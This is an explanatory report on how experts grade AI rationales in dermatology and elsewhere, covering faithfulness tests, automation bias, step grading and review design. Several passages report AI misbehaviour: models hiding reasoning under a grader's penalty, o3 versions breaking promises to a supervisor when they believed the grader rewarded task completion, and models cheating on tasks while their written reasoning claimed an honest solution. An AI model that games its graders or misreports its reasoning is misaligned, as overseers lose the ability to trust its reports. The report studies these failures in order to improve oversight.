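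The effect may not be the same size with expert grading. Google's penalty acted on the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, whereas experts often grade a short rationale written afterwards. Experts also disagree with one another, as the three dermatologists who graded explanations for Xu and colleagues did, so their verdicts would push the model less consistently in one direction. One small run can show that concealment is possible, but it is weak evidence of how much concealment a year of expert grading would produce.

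### Models that learn what their grader wants

The selection calculation treats a rationale's appeal as fixed, but a model could also learn what its graders like and adapt to them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The graders were automated.

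The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
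|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies differed only in what they had learned about the grader and the leadership, so the gap between them measures how much those beliefs affected behaviour. It grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The same tendency rose on average across 14 coding tests, though by different amounts. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so sensitivity to a grader can also produce good behaviour when the grader values the right thing.

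Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) explains mathematically why traits might spread during such training. It predicts that training on more varied tasks, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

A model with this tendency could damage expert review more than the table of approval rates suggests. Textbooks and published case reports describe what dermatologists consider a good reason, so a model could guess that citing a pigment network will please a reviewer without seeing any reviewer's grades. But Højmark and colleagues studied promises and coding style under automated grading. No one has tested whether models adjust medical or legal rationales to suit human experts.

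### The case for grading the steps

Some developers respond to these worries by grading only outcomes. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a speaker describes a project that used reinforcement learning to reward a model's actions, ignoring its reasoning to avoid teaching it to trick whoever graded that reasoning. The speaker concedes that an earlier stage of the training put some pressure on the reasoning.

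The first argument for grading steps as well as outcomes is that a correct answer can rest on bad reasoning. Suppose the model diagnoses melanoma because of the ink and a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. A grader who sees only the answer gives full marks, but one who also reads the rationale can at least withhold some if it cites a blue-white veil that isn't in the photograph. Developers can also use step grades to find where an argument went wrong, which they can't do with a single mark for the answer.

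The best-known evidence comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's solutions as right or wrong, and trained a second model on those marks. The second model then chose among many attempted solutions to each problem and was correct 78% of the time, against 72% for a model trained only on final answers. In medicine, Wu and colleagues improved diagnostic accuracy by training models on clinicians' reasons, though they rewarded imitation instead of grading steps.

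Defenders of step grading can answer the worry about concealment by pointing out that models also learn bad habits when no one grades their reasoning. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, the model ignored the suggestions.

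A diagnostic model could learn to rely on ink in the same way. Surgeons may be more likely to mark moles that worry them, so ink would often appear alongside melanoma, and rewarding correct diagnoses would strengthen the model's reliance on the ink. Experts who checked only the diagnoses would see accuracy improve.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't guarantee that it stays honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to cheat on tasks while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This happened when the training included a KL penalty, which penalises a model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Perhaps the penalty discouraged honest descriptions of cheating because the original model would rarely have written them.

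Defenders can also argue that Google's accident came from penalising the wrong thing. A dermatologist grading steps could give credit for the sentence "the ink may be affecting this score" and mark down only false or irrelevant claims about the skin. This would work only if the model sometimes made that admission and the dermatologist didn't dismiss it as bad medicine.

This reply works better for mathematics than for medicine. A grader can check a line of algebra without asking how she would have solved the problem, but deciding whether an irregular network justifies operating depends partly on professional judgement. Agarwal and colleagues recommend training on curated examples of correct reasoning to make explanations more faithful. A model trained this way could still repeat that reasoning while basing its answer on something else.

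Step grading can also magnify a preference for familiar reasoning. Suppose a reviewer approves 99% of familiar steps and 95% of equally sound but unfamiliar ones. If she judges each step independently and a rationale passes only when all five of its steps are approved, familiar rationales pass about 95% of the time (0.99⁵) and unfamiliar ones about 77% (0.95⁵). The gap grows from four percentage points per step to 18 per rationale. Step grading therefore seems safest where reviewers can check each step against something other than their own habits, such as a calculation, a photograph or a quoted statute.

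### What a doctor signs in Utah

Experts also approve individual decisions after a model is trained. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system can choose only from a short list.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes physician oversight that loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the system's decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that.

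A signature means something different at each stage. In the first, it means that a physician considers this treatment acceptable for this patient. She can decide that without knowing why the system chose it, just as a pharmacist can catch a dangerous dose without knowing how the doctor arrived at it. In the second stage, her signature comes too late to prevent a bad prescription, though it may lead to a correction. In the third, it means that she approves the sampled prescriptions, and it is only indirect evidence about the others.

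The first 100 signatures would be useful evidence about the system, but weaker than they might appear. If the physician rejected none of the 100 prescriptions and never missed a bad one, the true rate of bad prescriptions could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). If automation bias led her to miss half of the bad ones, the rate could be as high as 6%. With 500 clean reviews, these limits would fall to 0.6% and 1.2%. All of these figures assume that later patients resemble the first ones.

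Approval of individual prescriptions may be enough for mild acne, because the treatments are limited and a physician can judge the choice directly. The system's reasons would matter more if it relied on something that held for the first 500 patients but not for later ones, such as the lighting in their photographs. The approvals would not reveal this reliance.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

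Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name, as something overseers should be able to remain aware of.

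These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The National Law Review reported both dates in July 2026.

Knowing about automation bias is probably weak protection by itself, judging by the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The article does not mention confirmation bias, although an overseer who overrides correct advice because it is unfamiliar also makes the system less safe.

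Article 14 generally doesn't require a signature on each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a camera. With some exemptions for policing and border control, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Their signatures certify who the person in the picture is, which they can check by comparing the faces, without any account of how the system found the match.

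In most other cases, an overseer's approval shows only that they could have rejected the output and didn't. A dermatologist who signs off after reading the model's rationale about the pigment network can certify that the pigment network is irregular and that she would remove the mole, but she can't certify that the model based its score on the pigment network unless someone has tested the model with and without the ink.

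## How to test and redesign expert review

To test whether experts reward explanations that mirror their own reasoning, researchers would have to vary how closely a rationale resembles the reviewer's reasoning separately from how faithfully it reports the model's. They would also have to keep the model's answer the same.

### One mole, four rationales

Suppose the main analysis includes only moles that have both an irregular pigment network and a blue-white veil, that biopsies have shown to be melanomas, and that the model calls melanomas. Either sign is then a sound reason for the model's answer. Reviewers would also see harmless moles and wrong answers, so that they couldn't guess the pattern.

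Each dermatologist first diagnoses the mole and writes down her reasons. The researchers keep the cases in which she diagnosed melanoma and cited only one of the two signs. One version of the model relies on the network and the other on the veil. The researchers randomly choose which version she sees and which sign its rationale cites. The table shows the four combinations for a dermatologist who cited the network.

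| What decided the model's answer | Rationale cites the network | Rationale cites the veil |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Resembles her reasons, faithful | Differs from her reasons, unfaithful |
| The veil | Resembles her reasons, unfaithful | Differs from her reasons, faithful |

The veil rationale is the familiar one for a colleague who cited the veil, so researchers can compare how the two dermatologists grade the same text. Any difference in their grades can't then be due to the quality of the writing. Each dermatologist should grade only one rationale per mole, so that one rationale doesn't affect her view of another. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), an experiment on how arguments change people's view of an answer, used a similar rule to keep judgements independent.

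Reviewers who see only the text can't tell whether a rationale is faithful, because the same sentence appears in both rows of the table. Half of them should also see edited copies of the photograph, each with one sign removed, and the model's answer to each copy. If the answer changes when the veil is removed but not when the network is, a careful reviewer can tell that the rationale that cites the network is false. The experiment would show whether experts who can detect an unfaithful rationale mark it down.

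Some reviewers should also know beforehand that both signs are present and equally well supported, so that a match with their own reasoning is no further evidence that an explanation is sound.

### Models with a known rule

The simplest way to know a model's rule is to invent the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated jagged lines that each contained a peak or a valley, and told participants that an AI sorted them into two classes. There was no AI, and the researchers had made up the rule themselves, so they knew which stretch of each line an explanation should highlight. They could then shift the highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. Dermatology researchers could assign diagnoses by a rule in the same way, provided they told participants about the deception afterwards.

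Real language models can follow a planted rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) used routine emergency-department notes that models would normally rate as needing immediate care with a probability below 2%. Delaunay instructed the models to rate a note as immediate if it contained a code word such as "velvet". In 18 of the 86 cases, the active code word appeared alongside a decoy that the instruction mentioned but that didn't count. An explanation would be faithful if it cited the code word, but not if it cited the decoy.

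Code words such as "velvet" keep a model's medical knowledge out of the test, but no dermatologist would give one as a reason, so researchers would have to write the rule with real signs. They would then remove each sign in turn to check that the model used the rule. They should avoid rules that either of two signs can satisfy, because removing one changes nothing if the other is still there.

Another option is to train an image classifier on pictures that contain a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) placed images of clothing on unrelated backgrounds and added cues whose correlation with the correct class was set at up to 95%. This encourages the classifier to use the cue but doesn't guarantee that it will, so researchers only partly know what rule it follows.

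Baer and colleagues note as a limitation that their imaginary AI was always right, so a correct explanation was accurate about both the AI and the task. They suggest varying these two kinds of accuracy separately. For expert review, this would mean repeating the experiment with wrong diagnoses, where approving an explanation does the most harm.

### How many ratings it would take

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. These choices enter the calculation as 0.84 and 1.96. To detect a rise in approval from 60% to 75%, the number of independent ratings in each group is

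(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149.

So the experiment needs about 150 ratings of familiar rationales and 150 of unfamiliar ones. The same 300 ratings can be used to compare faithful with unfaithful rationales, with 75 in each cell of the table. But only reviewers who see the edited photographs can respond to faithfulness, so the half of the experiment with those photographs needs 300 ratings of its own. Testing whether the effect of resemblance is 15 points larger for unfaithful rationales than for faithful ones would take about four times as many ratings, because the comparison combines the random error of all four cells.

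An effect as small as the one Chanda and colleagues found among clinicians judging moles is much harder to detect. For a correlation of 0.087, the total number of ratings is

(2.80 / 0.0872)² + 3 ≈ 1,030,

where 0.0872 is the correlation after a standard adjustment called Fisher's transformation. With two equal groups, this correlation corresponds to approval rising from 60% to about 68%. An experiment with 300 ratings would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. If the true correlation were 0.23, as it was for melanomas alone, about 150 ratings in total would be enough.

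All of these figures assume independent ratings. A lenient dermatologist approves most of what she reads, so her twentieth rating adds less information than a first rating from someone new. If each reviewer gives m ratings, and any two of hers have a correlation of ρ, her ratings are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 20 ratings and a correlation of 0.2, that is 20 / 4.8 ≈ 4.2. Fifteen reviewers would then supply 300 ratings worth only about 63, and the experiment would need 72 reviewers.

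The loss is smaller if every reviewer grades all four kinds of rationale, because a reviewer's leniency raises all four grades and cancels out of the comparison. But a reviewer's preference for familiar reasons doesn't cancel out, and 15 reviewers provide only 15 examples of it. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting 200 people and combining each person's 20 test answers into a single score.

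### Measuring what approval is worth

A hospital can learn something about its own reviewers without running the full experiment. It could take archived cases in which tests have shown what decided the model's answer, and mix the model's rationales for those cases, unmarked, into the reviewers' normal work. For example, if wiping the ink off a mole changed the model's diagnosis, a rationale that cited only the pigment network was unfaithful. Because the cases are archived, no patient's treatment depends on a planted rationale.

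Suppose the reviewers approve 80 of 100 faithful rationales and 60 of 100 unfaithful ones. The likelihood ratio of an approval is

0.80 / 0.60 ≈ 1.33.

The odds that an approved rationale is faithful equal the odds before approval multiplied by this ratio. If half of all rationales are faithful, the odds rise from 1 to 1.33, a probability of 57%. The next table compares this team with three others, using invented figures.

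| Faithful rationales approved | Unfaithful rationales approved | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an approved rationale is faithful, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |

If a team approves 70% of faithful rationales and 70% of unfaithful ones, its approval carries no information about faithfulness, even though the team may look selective. If 90% of a model's rationales were faithful before review, a ratio of 1.33 would raise that share to only 92% among approved rationales, so the hospital's high success rate would be due to the model, not the review.

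With 100 planted rationales of each kind, the estimate of 1.33 has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.6. A second reviewer's approval would raise the probability from 57% to 64% if her mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's, but they probably wouldn't be, since a convincing text can mislead both. The planted rationales must also be as hard to detect as the model's ordinary ones, or the team will overestimate its skill.

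### Writing down a diagnosis first

A reviewer who commits to her own diagnosis before seeing the model's can't adopt the model's answer as her first impression. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that interventions that withhold the AI's advice or require an initial judgement reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Xu and colleagues' study of skin diagnosis, the order of advice had no clear effect on physicians.

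The hospital can also compare the reasons in her notes with the rationales she later approves. Without the notes, nobody can tell whether she favours reasoning like her own.

But writing down a view may make her more attached to it. If she has just written "irregular network", a rationale that cites the veil may read as a correction. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's diagnosis, which differed from theirs in 499 cases. They rejected the AI's advice in 104 of these, usually to keep their first diagnosis, and their final answer was right in only 33 of the 104. Professors rejected differing advice about twice as often as senior residents (34% against 16%), but their rejections were right no more often (11 of 26 against 14 of 30).

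These figures are compatible with attachment but don't establish it. All the clinicians diagnosed first, so there was no comparison group without a recorded view, and they accepted the AI's advice in most disagreements. Researchers could test for attachment by having some reviewers record their reasons immediately before grading and others a month earlier. A stronger preference for familiar rationales in the first group would suggest attachment, although the difference may also arise because reasons written a month earlier match reviewers' current thinking less well.

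The model should not see the reviewer's notes. In a sample of 58 cases from *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of clinicians working with an AI, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have anchored on what the clinicians had entered, and a reviewer could easily mistake the resulting agreement for independent support.

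A model given a reviewer's answer can also generate arguments against it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), participants decided first, then read an argument that the AI's choice was better than theirs. They relied on wrong advice about as much as people who had received an ordinary explanation without deciding first. The researchers suggest that explanations aimed at a person's own choice were persuasive enough to undo the benefit of deciding first.

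The main drawback is the time the reviewer needs to work through the case herself. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two workflows among 19 veterinary radiologists and suggests that AI may help most when it disrupts people's thinking least. A hospital could measure the preference for familiar reasoning by asking reviewers for written reasons on only a random sample of cases.

### Two scores instead of one

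Separate scores for soundness and faithfulness would stop reviewers from using one mark for both, but reviewers may still not judge the two independently. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements about the explanations, including whether they were complete and whether they helped people understand the AI. Participants who rated an explanation highly on one statement tended to rate it highly on the others (correlations of 0.65 to 0.83), but the ratings were only weakly correlated with how well people could predict the AI's decisions (at most 0.24).

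Reviewers should score soundness and faithfulness using different evidence. They can judge soundness from the photograph and the rationale, but they should score faithfulness only after seeing how the model responds to altered cases. If they haven't seen this, they should choose "can't tell".

Existing grading schemes offer little help with faithfulness. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, October 2026) surveyed forms for grading trainee doctors, tests for medical AI and general methods for scoring long texts. It compared them on six aspects of reasoning, such as how well a model sums up the patient's problem, weighs possible diagnoses and expresses uncertainty, and identified faithfulness as "the clearest gap". Forms for trainees mostly assume that what someone writes is a meaningful account of their reasoning. Jiang and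 colleagues consider this assumption much shakier for a language model.

The survey identified only one clinical study that tested faithfulness by intervention, the redaction experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. It left out a similar experiment by Bolla and colleagues, and may have missed others because one person screened the sources without keeping a complete search log. The gap is probably still real, since both experiments used multiple-choice questions and neither produced a scheme for grading free text about a patient's full record.

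An average mark is not enough to judge soundness. The survey describes a test by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those critical to safety. Jiang and colleagues propose capping the score of any answer that omits something critical, however good the rest is. A review form with this cap takes longer to write and fill in because someone has to decide for each case which omissions are dangerous.

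### Asking reviewers to predict the model

A hospital could ask a dermatologist to predict the model's output if the ink were removed from the image, instead of asking her whether the rationale seems faithful. Wrong predictions would show that the rationale was misleading, even if she found it convincing.

Baer and colleagues' results show that a rating can miss a lot. Their participants, online volunteers with degrees but no expertise in any relevant field, predicted the imaginary AI's decisions from the highlights.

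| Share of the highlight in the right place | Decisions predicted correctly | Said they understood how the AI worked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the group with the worst explanations could hardly predict the AI, yet more than a third of them said they understood it. The 85% group scored 63%, which was too close to the top group's score to tell whether a small error in the explanation does harm.

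Predicting an AI's decisions correctly doesn't prove that someone knows the rule it uses. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of decisions correctly from fully accurate highlights, only 12 could name the feature the AI used. The others may have learned to use the highlight without being able to say why it worked. A reviewer should therefore predict the AI's answer and state which change in the photograph would alter it.

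Experts can often predict a competent model's output from medical knowledge alone. Studies of simulatability account for this by comparing predictions made with and without the explanation. The altered cases also have to cover influences that nobody expects, such as the ink.

Preparing and answering such cases is slow. Ten predictions for each of 50 rationales come to 500 judgements from every reviewer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with people are hard to scale and that researchers have begun to replace the participants with language models, but these can predict the answer without using the explanation. A faster option is to let reviewers question the model themselves, as a few law students did in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI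 took less effort than solving the task, so the tool for altering a case has to be quick to use.

### Reviewers who reason differently

If experts favour their own kind of reasoning, a panel's verdict depends on who sits on it. Suppose 80% of dermatologists look for the network and 20% for the veil, and each approves 75% of the sound rationales that match their own habits and 60% of those that don't. A panel with the same mix as the profession would approve 72% of network rationales and 63% of veil rationales, although the two kinds are equally sound. A panel with equal numbers of each group would approve 67.5% of both.

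The hospital could use reviewers' recorded reasons to choose a balanced panel. It should average the grades or look into disagreements rather than take a majority vote, which would favour one school's preference if that school dominated the panel. This requires at least two reviewers for each rationale, which also helps because a single mark can be unreliable, as Marcoci and colleagues found with intelligence reports.

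However, balancing the panel does not help reviewers detect unfaithful explanations. If the ink determined the answer, the network rationale and the veil rationale are both false, but each will seem familiar to one group of experts.

### A traffic light for wrong advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial reported in 2026, tested a way to make physicians more careful without changing the advice or its explanation. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

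Half of the physicians also received a nudge. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a rating and a coloured light for the case at hand. According to the trial's registry entry, the light depended on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was higher but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

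Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But the overall score doesn't show whether the physicians became better at telling good advice from bad or just more suspicious of all advice. It also doesn't separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure.

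Three models can rate a recommendation in moments, but the nudge depends on their noticing the error. One of the three, GPT-5.1, was in effect checking work from its own model family. Errors that researchers insert on purpose may also be easier to notice than those a model makes by itself. And a warning that a diagnosis may be wrong doesn't help a physician judge whether the rationale is faithful.

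### Should experts judge only soundness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. This suggests a simpler arrangement, in which experts decide whether the reasons are good and engineers test whether the model used them. Jiang and colleagues similarly recommend measuring faithfulness in a separate study that alters the inputs, because a checklist can verify what a rationale states but not why the model stated it.

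Engineers are better placed to split a rationale into single claims and check each one against the model's behaviour, much as *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does. Delaunay could test up to 512 altered versions of an input in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on fast models that return only probabilities, but the same work would take 4 to 41 minutes on a model that writes out its answers. Young paid $48.99 to have a language model judge 10,276 chains of thought, which is less than any panel of dermatologists could charge for that much work.

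However, standard technical criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose a model gives the inked mole a melanoma score of 0.95, and engineers then hide parts of the photograph.

| Feature the rationale cites | Score with only that feature visible | Score with only that feature hidden |
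|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Ink | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The sufficiency criterion favours the network, because it best preserves the score by itself, while the comprehensiveness criterion favours the ink, because removing it lowers the score most. Such conflicts also occur in practice. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures of faithfulness disagreed on an average of 48% of explanations for a set of common-sense questions.

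A test can also miss an influence altogether. In an example from Delaunay, a note contains two warning signs, each enough for an urgent rating. Removing one lowers the log-odds of that rating from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%. On planted rules of this kind, a standard method using probabilities detected 57% to 82% of the links between code words, while a version using log-odds detected 89% to 100%. Engineers can use planted rules to find out which tests to trust.

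Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation has to justify the choice between criteria. Their example is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. They examine a bank's procedure for selecting those reasons and conclude that the law and the purpose of the notice support some of its choices but leave others open. Someone who understands credit law has to help settle the rest. Similarly, a hospital that fears hidden shortcuts should test whether the diagnosis stays the same when the ink is removed, and dermatologists know better than engineers which marks, lighting and instruments to remove.

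The division of labour also doesn't solve the original problem with the experts. A dermatologist who judges only soundness can still prefer sound reasons that resemble her own, so she still needs recorded views and colleagues who reason differently. She is also likely to assume that a sound reason is the one the model used unless the test result appears beside it. The objection is correct that she shouldn't grade faithfulness by reading. She should help choose the alterations, engineers should run them, and she should see the rationale for the inked mole with a note that the diagnosis changes when the ink is removed.
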